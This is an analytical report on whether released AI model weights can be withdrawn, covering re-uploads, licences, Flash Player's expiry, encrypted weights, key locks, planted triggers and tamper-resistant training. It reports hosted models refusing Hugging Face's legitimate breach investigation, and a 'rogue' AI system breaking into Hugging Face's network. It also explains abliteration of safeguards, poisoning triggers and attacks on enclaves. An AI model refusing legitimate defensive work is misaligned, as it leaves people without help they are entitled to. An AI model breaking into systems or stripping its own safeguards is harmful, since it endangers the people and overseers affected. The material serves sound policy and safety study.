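Hugging Face cannot access a file on someone's disk. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, trace this to git, the version-tracking system that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub both use. Git gives each user a copy to keep, change and republish, and the copy never contacts the original, so there is "no effective 'kill switch'". Even a warning may not reach users, because many take their copy from someone else's modified version, and if the person who made that version has lost interest, nobody passes the warning on.

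### Models that their own providers took back

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. They had skipped a required pre-release check for toxic output, and apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" it, Android Authority reported. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

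OctoAI, a cloud company, had also copied the model. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could start offering it to customers. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for Microsoft's name for the model could have missed it.

Nobody had found anything wrong with WizardLM-2, so the surviving copies may have done no harm. But Microsoft took the weights down within hours, when few people can have had a copy, and that was still too late to withdraw the model.

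Microsoft had a stronger reason to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long spoken conversations and can imitate a voice from a recording. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) dates the release to 25 August 2025. Volunteers made a backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed the code and models, according to the vibevoice-community project page (2025). Microsoft's page returned the next day without the code. Microsoft explained that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

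Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice only in part. Its page still links to the weights of the smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, while a copy of its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger one as "Disabled". The volunteers' page links to both. They have also added tools for fine-tuning, which can adapt the model to a new voice, so the backup now offers more than they first set out to save. In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller speech model without voice cloning, which gives anyone who wants to clone a voice a reason to prefer the old one.

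Other copies of the larger model are on Hugging Face itself. LeeAeron uploaded one, *VibeVoice 7B*, with weights obtained from another repository, ModelScope. LeeAeron argues that the MIT License, under which Microsoft released the model, allows anyone to redistribute the weights, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. That page showed 64 downloads in a month. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, a version that cstr converted for home computers, had 1,890 downloads in a month about eight months after the withdrawal. Checking files against a list of the original hashes would not have identified the converted file.

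Some people back up models while the originals are still available. A Hugging Face account called *backups* held 15 models, including a large DeepSeek model and a component of VibeVoice. Its description asks Hugging Face not to delete it, which the company could do because the backups are stored on its site.

Google took a more limited step with its open-weight model Gemma in late 2025. Gemma had invented criminal allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to news articles that did not exist. In a statement on 1 November, quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a website for developers, and that it had never intended this use. Google removed Gemma from the site. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* notes that developers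 could still use the model through Google's API or download the weights.

This suited Google's stated aim, since someone with a casual question is unlikely to set up a model at home to ask it. It did not change the model's tendency to invent things, which is in the weights. Senator Marsha Blackburn sent Google a second letter on 21 November. In the press release *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), her office accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully to the first letter.

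### Civitai's banned models

The largest documented case of re-uploading began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Users had made sexual images with such models without the subjects' consent, and Civitai's payment processors did not want to be associated with that. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

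Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. Civitai's announcement of the ban then allowed "a short period of time" before deletion. The Discord group grew to hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

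On Hugging Face the models had names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists built a separate website where visitors can enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash to get sample images and links to the new copies.

By these figures, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share may be higher, because the archivists were still uploading when 404 Media counted. Even so, the ban probably made most of the models harder to find, and the archivists' website helps only people who know about it.

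The hashes that helped the archivists could also have helped Hugging Face find copies among its own files, at least those nobody had altered. 404 Media traced copies of the deleted models using a spreadsheet of the models and their hashes from two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. Hugging Face could have run the same kind of check, but it would first have needed a rule to enforce. Its policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions.

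### One takedown among thousands

The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had turned out better at finding security flaws than planned. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. The company published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai could delay or cancel the release only until then, while it still controlled the weights.

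The safeguards did not last long. Researchers can "abliterate" a model by finding and removing the small part of its internal machinery that determines whether it refuses a request. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers these results and what Hugging Face did next.

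In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai was still available behind a gate. A different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available, and its creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

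Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. A model that answers everything is not necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular abliteration tool, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration just turns a model into "an answering machine". That could justify leaving up most of the 6,500, but it is much harder to justify keeping a model advertised for attacks while removing a near-identical one. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

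Hugging Face's enforcement had been uneven before. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that in July 2025, journalists sent the company the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, and it removed only some of them. The title of an earlier 404 Media article, *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, describes a more political inconsistency.

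A determined attacker can abliterate GLM-5.3 without Hugging Face's help, because the original weights and the tools are both public. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but distinguishes between criminals doing the work themselves and a popular site offering the result to everyone. That difference is the best argument for takedowns, though how much it matters depends on the model. Removing safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes some skill, but KIberblick puts the minimum needed to run the model at 217 GB, so many people who could download an abliterated copy couldn't run it.

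### Distribution without a repository

A model can also spread through BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces and lets everyone downloading it send pieces to others at the same time. A short link containing a hash identifies the file, and each downloader's program checks the pieces against that hash. No company stores the file for everyone, so there is no single page to take down. A court can order a website to remove the link, but people can post it anywhere else because it is only a line of text.

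A torrent stays available only while somebody with a complete set of pieces keeps a computer online to share it, which is called seeding. Seeding a 605 GB model ties up a good part of a disk and a lot of bandwidth for no reward, whereas a film of a few gigabytes needs little of either. Seeders' internet addresses are normally visible to the people they share with, so a government that banned a model could look for the people seeding it.

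Few people seem to have copied open models to other hosts so far. In September 2026, after news that the chip maker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face, NitrAI warned in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face* that one company would control both the hardware and the main store of open models. The discussion mentions a very early-stage, torrent-supported registry whose developers were looking for people to download and seed models. One participant who publishes models said their trained weights could be found only on Hugging Face because the files were too large to host reasonably on another site.

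Deleting an obscure model from Hugging Face might come close to ending public access, because nobody else kept a copy online. Popular models have many more potential seeders, and people would try hardest to save these models if a government or provider tried to withdraw them.

### How much harm the last copies can do

Suppose that 50,000 people have downloaded a model, and that somebody could delete installed copies with a success rate of 99.9%. Repository takedowns delete none, so this is generous. The number of copies left is easy to estimate:

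expected survivors = N × (1 − p)

If there are N copies and each removal has a probability p of succeeding, about N(1 − p) copies will remain. With N = 50,000 and p = 0.999, that is about 50 copies.

If each removal succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is p multiplied by itself N times:

chance of no survivors = p^N

For 50,000 copies, these formulas give the following results.

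| Success rate per copy | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 50 | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9986% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 0.05 | 95% |

An even chance of removing every copy therefore requires a success rate of about 99.9986%, or one failure in roughly 72,000 attempts.

This result depends heavily on failures being independent. If a delete command normally reaches every copy but fails completely one time in a thousand, the average success rate is still 99.9%, but the chance that no copy survives is now also 99.9%. Real removals would have some shared failures like this, such as a broken server. Some owners would also keep a copy on a disconnected drive, which no improvement to the server could fix. If 50 of 50,000 owners did that, 50 copies would remain even if every other copy were deleted.

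For ordinary malware, leaving only 50 of 50,000 copies is an excellent result. A password-stealing app harms each phone's owner separately, so removing 99.9% of the copies reduces the harm by about 99.9%. Some faults in AI models work the same way. If a model gives bad medical advice, the number of people it misleads depends mostly on how many people use it.

Deliberate misuse is different because the people planning it have the strongest motive to hide their copies. Suppose that five of the 50,000 owners want to use the model to attack computer systems. If the surviving copies were a random sample, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five still had one. But if all five hide their copies successfully, deleting every other copy takes the model only from the 49,995 owners who did not plan to use it for attacks.

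Anyone who still has a copy can also share it. If a single re-upload were downloaded 1,890 times a month, as cstr's converted VibeVoice model is, it would replace all 50,000 copies in a little over two years. This is only a rough estimate, since one person may download a file several times and a more capable model would attract more interest. A repository can't delete the surviving copies, but by removing each re-upload quickly, it can stop 50 copies from becoming thousands again.

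### Licences that reserve a right to restrict use

Several licences for open-weight models give the provider a right that sounds much like remote disabling. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote one called OpenRAIL-M for releasing models openly while forbidding certain harmful uses. In paragraph 7, the licensor reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the licence, to update the model electronically and to modify its output. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a related licence, based on the same earlier BigScience licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, contains a later one with the same phrase about remote restriction.

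Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover versions before Gemma 4, which has a separate licence. Under these terms, Google reserves the right to restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" breaks them. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete all copies of Gemma and any models derived from it, including distilled models.

Both licences allow the provider to restrict use only when someone has broken the terms, and BigScience describes its copyright permission as "irrevocable". If Google discovered a dangerous fault in an old Gemma model, a user who had kept to the terms would not have to delete it. BigScience's licence comes closer to a recall because it requires users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version, though what counts as reasonable is open to dispute.

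The provider has no technical means of restricting use remotely, because anyone with a copy can run the weights without contacting it. "Remotely" could have practical force where a cloud company runs the model, because the licensor can tell that company to stop. If someone runs the model on a private laptop, the provider would have to learn of the breach, find the person and go to court. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a commentary by people who worked on the licence, leaves enforcement to each licensor. It suggests that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, but acknowledges that they might not be enough.

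Gagnon and colleagues propose giving providers a broader legal right. Under their "Modifiable" licences, or M-licences, whoever released a model could require all users to move to a new version, accept new limits on use or stop using it, even if those users had done nothing wrong. The provider would have to act in good faith, to prevent harm or liability, and treat all users alike. It could not, for example, cancel a competitor's licence or start charging for a model that had been free.

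Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses how people move, released to prevent accidents at work. The developer later learns that others use it for mass surveillance, identifying people by their walk. An M-licence would let the developer ban that use for everyone, or revoke the licence if there were too many abuses to ban one by one. Users would have 30 days to comply. Companies need time because replacing a model can mean retesting and readjusting a whole product, but 30 days would be far too long for a model that was helping people break into computers. Gagnon and colleagues say the period should be proportional to the problem.

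An M-licence would have helped Microsoft somewhat. It had released WizardLM-2 under the permissive Apache licence, which it could not revoke. With a right to revoke, Microsoft could have told OctoAI to stop offering the model and asked Hugging Face to remove the re-uploads. If VibeVoice had also had an M-licence, LeeAeron could not have argued that the licence still allowed redistribution. US law already gives websites a strong incentive to act on copyright complaints, although it is unsettled how far copyright protects model weights.

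It would not have deleted anything from a laptop. Gagnon and colleagues admit that enforcement would for now depend on informing users, and suggest doing so through newsletters, repository alerts and the scanning tools companies already use to check software licences. These would reach businesses with lawyers and something to lose, but someone who cloned voices for fraud would ignore them.

The proposal also conflicts with what many people mean by open source. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights over software, holds that a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence when the user has done nothing wrong. Gagnon and colleagues expect some users to avoid M-licensed models for this reason. They respond that companies increasingly build products that can switch between models, and that some developers would release more models if they could later withdraw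 them. The second point is plausible, but they give no evidence of how many developers would release more.

### The case for models that nobody can withdraw

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed a model that no provider could restrict. An autonomous AI system had broken into its network and carried out tens of thousands of actions. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials before Hugging Face cut it off. Staff had to go through a huge volume of logs to understand the attack, and they turned first to leading hosted models.

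The hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide by a Hugging Face staff member, explains that this kind of investigation requires submitting large amounts of real attack material. A filter that looks for signs of hacking can easily flag the investigator as a hacker by mistake. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run itself.

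Later coverage gave GLM-5.2's role more prominence. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that role with American talk of banning open-weight models, and identifies the attacker as a "rogue" OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SiliconANGLE gives GLM-5.2 a smaller role, reporting that it helped to analyse the attack and that Hugging Face stopped it.

The hosted models refused requests but had not been withdrawn. Hugging Face was still stuck for the same reason as a customer after a withdrawal, since another company decided whether the model would answer. Hosted providers can give trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but defenders would have to arrange that before an attack. They would also have to prepare an open model in advance, as Boudier recommends, but would not need anyone's approval. Hugging Face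 has a commercial interest in this advice, and attackers can run GLM-5.2 without safeguards just as easily.

The more general argument for downloadable weights is continuity, because a hospital or factory that has tested a downloaded model can keep using exactly that model for years, whatever happens to the provider. The US government's letter led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, pointed out that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next morning and promised to publish its weights, which no such letter could then withdraw.

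Researchers also benefit, because they can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights and examine a model's inner workings without asking its provider. Gagnon and colleagues want developers to be able to revoke licences, but still credit public releases with the scrutiny that uncovered bias, privacy and security problems. The work on fingerprinting depended on open weights, as did the research that led to abliteration. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers behind the latter, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether repositories should host the results.

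Independence from governments and companies matters most where people distrust whoever could withdraw a model. Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment processors. That pressure was aimed at abusive material, but the same pressure could be applied to a model that a government merely found embarrassing. Two of the re-uploaded Civitai models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Someone who keeps a copy on a private disk is the only person who decides whether to use it for satire or abuse.

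Much of this case is compatible with repository takedowns. When Hugging Face deletes a model's page, hospitals and researchers who have already saved the weights can keep using them, and only people who try to download them later lose access. An M-licence would go further, since a law-abiding hospital would have to stop using a revoked model, but a criminal would keep using it. To stop both, the provider would need some control over whether their copies run.

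## Locks built into the model or its program

A provider that wants to stop copies it can't reach has to build a shutoff into the software before release. Adobe did this with Flash Player, a browser add-on that for years ran much of the web's animation, video and games.

### Flash Player's expiry date

In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash Player at the end of 2020. From 12 January 2021 the player blocked Flash content. It took the date from the computer's clock, according to the blog Data Horde, and from midnight it showed an information button in place of the content. A game that was already open kept working until the user reloaded the page.

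Adobe built the cutoff date into Flash Player, so it did not have to send a command when the day came. NDTV reported that the date check had been in earlier releases for some time, so skipping the final update didn't avoid it. A built-in date also works on offline computers, which no delete command can reach. But it only disables the program, and Adobe warned that the player could stay on a computer until the owner uninstalled it. Browser makers were also dropping Flash, so many users could not have run it even without Adobe's block.

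Adobe left businesses two official ways to keep using Flash. Administrators could list websites on which Flash would still run, though Adobe strongly discouraged this and offered no support for it. Companies could also buy updated versions and security fixes from HARMAN, Adobe's licensing partner.

Other users found their own ways to keep running Flash. Just after 8 am on 12 January, railway staff in the Chinese city of Dalian could not open their timetables, which they normally read through a Flash page in a browser. The Drive's *Adobe Flash Shutdown Halts Chinese Railroad for Over 16 Hours* reports that the failure affected as many as 30 stations and that a pirated copy of Flash ended it. According to HotHardware's *Adobe Finally Kills Flash*, the staff took an older version from a backup computer they had kept offline. Kaspersky's *A world without Adobe Flash* (2021) says accounts differ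 on how severe the incident was. It also reports that South Africa's tax authority released its own browser just to keep its Flash forms working.

Kaspersky points out that anyone who tested Adobe's last update, from 8 December, would have found nothing wrong, because the player worked normally until its expiry date. Adobe had given more than three years' notice, but some organisations learned of the expiry only when their screens went blank.

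### Five ways to lock a model

Providers could lock an AI model in at least five ways. They differ in what the device owner receives and can change.

| Design | What the provider ships | What the lock checks | Who holds the secret | What the device owner can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date or licence check | Readable weights and a runner | The date, or a reply from a licence server | The licence server, if there is one | The runner and the clock |
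| Encrypted weights | Weights that only an approved, protected runner can open | The state of the chip and its software | A key service that follows the provider's rules | Very little, except whether the machine runs |
| Key-dependent weights | Readable weights that work properly only with a key | The user's input | The provider and every authorised user | The weights and the input |
| Planted trigger | Readable weights with a hidden reaction | The text the model receives | The provider | The weights and the input |
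| Tamper-resistant training | Readable weights that are hard to retrain | Nothing | Nobody | The weights, with more effort |

### A date or licence check in the runner

In the design closest to Adobe's, the program that runs the model checks the date, or checks with a licence server that the model is still approved. The provider can sign each licence so that users can't forge one. The check adds little delay and doesn't change the model's answers.

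A lock built into the program that runs a model works only if the device owner uses that program. Most Flash content needed Adobe's player, whereas several free programs can open a weights file in a common format. A provider could write an expiry date into the file's header, but a program such as llama.cpp would stop running the model on that date only if its developers had chosen to make it do so.

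The weakness is more general than this one design:

1. To produce output, a processor has to calculate with the actual weights, so they must exist in usable form somewhere on the device.
2. A device owner who can read them in that form can also copy them.
3. Any runner that does the same calculations with the same weights produces essentially the same output.
4. A check in one runner therefore can't bind an owner who is free to use another.

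If this is right, a lock can stop a determined owner only by hiding the weights from that owner. Hidden weights are not open weights, because a researcher could not examine them and a hospital could not fine-tune them or move them to a runner of its choice. So a provider can't offer both open weights and a dependable way to withdraw them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes sharing weights as irreversible.

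The argument applies to determined owners, who are a minority. Many people would use the program that came with the model and never look for another, so an expiry date might still end most use of the model.

Homomorphic encryption is, in theory, also an exception to the first step. It allows calculation with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the weights would not have to appear in readable form. According to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) in *Confidential LLM Inference*, it can multiply running time and data size by up to 10,000. At that upper figure, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 28 hours, so for now a lock that hides the weights has to rely on hardware.

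### Encrypted weights in a protected part of the chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs code and holds data the device owner is not meant to read or change. A provider can encrypt a model's weights and release the key only to such an environment, after the device proves what hardware and software it is running, which is called attestation.

NVIDIA has published designs for businesses that want to run a provider's private model on their own servers. Its *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of the open-source version to May 2026. NVIDIA argues that a hosted model protects the weights but requires customers to send out their data, while open weights let customers keep their data in-house but leave the weights exposed. It markets encrypted weights on the customer's premises as protection for both sides.

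NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process, which in outline works as follows:

1. The provider encrypts the weights, prepares and signs the software that will run them, and sets the rules for releasing the key.
2. The customer starts this software on its own server, in a virtual machine whose memory other programs on the server can't read.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns reports on its processor, AI chip and software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
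4. The verifier compares the reports with a list of approved values. It rejects altered software, disabled security features and cancelled credentials.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Unlike in the first design, the customer can't swap in another runner, because the check would fail and the key would not arrive. The customer can still refuse to start the model or switch the server off, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists such interruptions among the risks it doesn't cover. These interruptions don't weaken a withdrawal, because they only stop the model sooner.

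To withdraw the model, the provider disables the key. One test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that decryption then fail when the machine starts, and that the service not run on its old permission. The encrypted file may stay on the disk, but the customer can't use it, which in the terms used for phones is remote disabling.

The withdrawal may not take effect at once. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so a model that is already running could continue until the next restart. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, part of the documentation for a system that lets several organisations train a model together, instead describes continuous checks and an automatic shutdown when one fails. In NVIDIA's workflow, the provider loads the key into a key-management system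 on the customer's premises, so the provider presumably needs a connection to that system, or the customer's help, to disable the key.

Companies have begun to use this kind of protection. According to NVIDIA, Google offers its Gemini models in preview on servers at customers' own sites. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the voice-AI company Deepgram and a joint project by Dell and SpaceXAI as users. The advertised benefits are privacy and protection against theft, and the ability to withdraw a model is largely a by-product.

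#### The cost in speed

Encryption slows large servers only slightly. NVIDIA tested it on its B300 chips, running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters under 14 combinations of workload and text length. Encryption reduced the amount of text the system produced by between 1.0% and 7.5%, or 3.9% on average. Only two of the 14 tests reached the "98% of performance" that NVIDIA advertises, but even the largest reduction would hardly deter a business from using encryption.

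Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found losses of 4 to 8% on an older NVIDIA chip, the H100. They also ran smaller models on ordinary Intel server processors, where protection reduced output by less than 10% and lengthened the wait for each fragment of text by less than 20%. When they spread a model over two processors, one type of protection caused losses of 12 to 24%, partly because the processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

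This is harder on phones. Many have TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a small secure area from the rest of the system, but its designers intended it for small tasks. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the straightforward approach with Llama 3 8B, which takes 8 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Preparing the secure area and loading the model took 11.6 seconds. Reading a prompt of 512 text fragments took another 164 seconds because the secure area couldn't use the device's AI accelerator.

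Wang and colleagues' system loads each part of the weights shortly before the calculation needs it, and lets the secure area temporarily use the accelerator. The first fragment of an answer took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to arrive than with an unprotected version that loaded its weights in the same way, and the rest arrived 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. They measured this on a development board with a mobile-type processor, so results on a phone could differ, but the delays are small enough for everyday use.

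Other designs keep only light calculations in the secure area. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes systems that disguise the weights and send them to the ordinary, faster part of the device for the heavy calculations. This saves secure memory, but the protection then depends on the disguise. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can undermine some disguises using similar public models.

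Small devices and personal computers could also have such locks. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a program that checks an encrypted model's signature inside TrustZone before decrypting and running the model there. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to tie a licence for the weights to one device, so that a copy of the weights would be useless on any other.

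#### When the owner has the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack that used equipment on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, whole industries rely on the protected environments of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. AMD does not plan a fix. It considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel (2025) takes the same position. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

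That limit is reasonable for a cloud company, which can lock its data centre and mainly fears remote intruders and dishonest tenants. It is much less suitable for withdrawing a model, because the person the lock has to stop may own the server and have physical access to it. A physical attack requires skill and equipment, so most customers would never try it. But if even one succeeds and publishes the weights, the provider has in effect released an open-weight model, and disabling keys does nothing to the published copies.

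### Weights that need a key

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) starts from the problem that once a working copy has left the protected hardware, any remaining lock has to be in the weights. Several research groups have therefore trained models to work properly only when the user supplies a secret.

*Identity Lock* (2025) describes models that give accurate answers only after the right "wake words", much as a voice assistant responds to its name. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) adds a mathematical step that scrambles the model's intermediate numbers. The method also trains the model on examples with and without a secret key, and a request without the key produces only a dummy response.

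*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) presents a method for locking individual abilities, such as mathematics or programming, so that a chatbot company could charge extra for them. The method uses adapters to make the model refuse requests for a locked ability. The model refused 100% of such requests and lost less than 7% of its performance on unlocked abilities. Fewer than 5% of attempts to get round the lock succeeded. The paper calls earlier password-locked models inadequate, partly because users can evade the lock or share passwords.

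These numbers are for a hosted chatbot, whose users send it text and never have the weights. Someone with the weights can also alter them, so the 5% is weak evidence of how well a lock of this type would work on a private computer. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* observes that most earlier key schemes assume the weights don't change after release, although businesses often fine-tune their models every week or month. Its own scheme is meant to let authorised users update the model without removing the need for the key.

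If a model's weights need a key to work, a thief who gets the file but not the key can't get the model working by changing the runner. But a withdrawal mostly affects people who already have both. The provider can't take back a key that thousands of customers know. It can train a new version with a new key, but the old version will still work with the old key. A provider could instead keep the key from its customers and deliver it to protected hardware each time the model starts, but then the protection comes from the hardware.

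### A hidden trigger that disables the model

A provider could also train a model to stop working when its input contains a particular piece of text. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studies of sabotage, in which an attacker plants the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows how little training data such a trigger takes. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 doctored samples scattered at random through the normal data. A successfully altered model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. Success depended mainly on the number of doctored samples and hardly on the amount of clean data. A provider that controls its own training data could therefore plant a trigger with little effort, and the trigger should make little difference to ordinary answers.

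Using the trigger to withdraw a model would be much harder, because somebody has to include the text in the model's input, and on a private laptop the device owner controls that input. A model that browses the web might load a page where the provider had placed the trigger. Even then the weights wouldn't change, so the model would work as before in a new conversation without the trigger.

A date could serve as the trigger instead. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions research on models that change their behaviour when their input contains a date after a certain cutoff, and on others that react to events from after their training without being told the date. This would put an expiry date in the weights, and unlike Adobe's, it would stay with them whichever program ran them. But a model has no clock and can only infer the date from the text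 it receives. A request for a soup recipe may contain no clue, and a story set in 2040 might make a current model behave as if it had expired. The provider would also have to choose the date during training, before it knew of any fault, so models without faults would expire too.

The trigger would also have to stay secret, because anyone who learned it could use it to disable other people's models, for instance by putting it in an email that a company's AI system would read. Researchers are also working on ways to expose triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes training that makes models better at recognising their own hidden triggers, and tests it on five kinds of trigger, including one that makes a model produce gibberish. Users who found a provider's trigger this way could not easily tell it from sabotage, and might reasonably stop trusting the provider's models.

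### Training that resists tampering

The last design is instead meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove, so that a provider has less reason to withdraw the model. If this had worked for GLM-5.3, people could not have stripped its safeguards so soon after the release. The design doesn't stop anyone from running the original weights, so it can't end the use of a model that was faulty when it was released.

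Claims for such methods have often been too optimistic. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that researchers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while outside testers find that the best methods last only several hundred. The paper offers a common set of tests to settle such disagreements and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models.

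Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by measuring how much retraining it took for the model to score above 60% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. All ten failed under ordinary retraining once the researchers varied its settings. With TAR, a well-known method, the model scored only 31% after 510 steps at one setting but passed 60% after about 66 steps at another.

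Rosati and colleagues then built their own defence, SpecDef. It rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives almost the same answers but reacts violently to small changes. Retraining adjusts weights in small steps, and the more sharply the error curves as the weights change, the smaller each step has to be. For the best standard method on a simple, bowl-shaped problem, the number of steps is roughly

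minimum steps ≈ √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε)

where L measures the sharpness of the curve, D is the distance from the starting weights to the goal, and ε is the error the trainer will accept. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the minimum by 100.

In the experiments, SpecDef usually made retraining fail rather than just slowing it. When the researchers multiplied the selected numbers by 10,000, every attempt to restore the hazardous knowledge with the usual training method ruined the 8-billion-parameter model before it could relearn the material. With Muon, another training method, the model survived some attempts at 10,000 but none at 100,000. Stopping some other kinds of attack also required a larger multiplier. The defence takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model, and even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on standard tests by no more than about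 one point. Its main drawback is that it obstructs all retraining, so a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

The paper's most important result is a proof that an attacker who understands a defence of this kind can restore normal training by making the model somewhat larger. The work required grows only with the logarithm of the defence's multiplier, so each further thousandfold increase in the multiplier adds about the same amount of work. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing retraining. Rosati and colleagues still see a use for SpecDef against accidental misuse and unskilled tampering, but say that security against motivated attackers will require some other principle.

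Researchers are still working on other approaches. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores exposing a model to more simulated attacks during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends investing more in safeguards built into open-weight models, including removing dangerous knowledge, but calls these safeguards early-stage. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect slow progress: if a provider can easily steer a model towards safer behaviour, malicious users can often steer it back by similar means. It describes preventing unauthorised steering in highly capable open-weight models as an unsolved engineering problem.

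### The offline dilemma

Encrypting the weights comes closest to letting a provider withdraw a model, because the device continues to need a decryption key from the provider. The provider then has to decide how long a device may run the model before requesting the key again.

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days. If the provider withdraws the model an hour after a device has renewed, that device can run it for almost 30 more days. If devices renew only when their licences expire, and the renewals are spread evenly over the month, the share still running the model after t days is

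share still running = 1 − t ÷ 30

Half of them would still be running it after 15 days. A shorter licence ends use sooner but makes honest users more dependent on the licence server. The table shows the results for different licence periods under the same assumptions.

| Licence period | Longest use after withdrawal | Devices still running after 3 days | Devices stopped by a one-day server outage |
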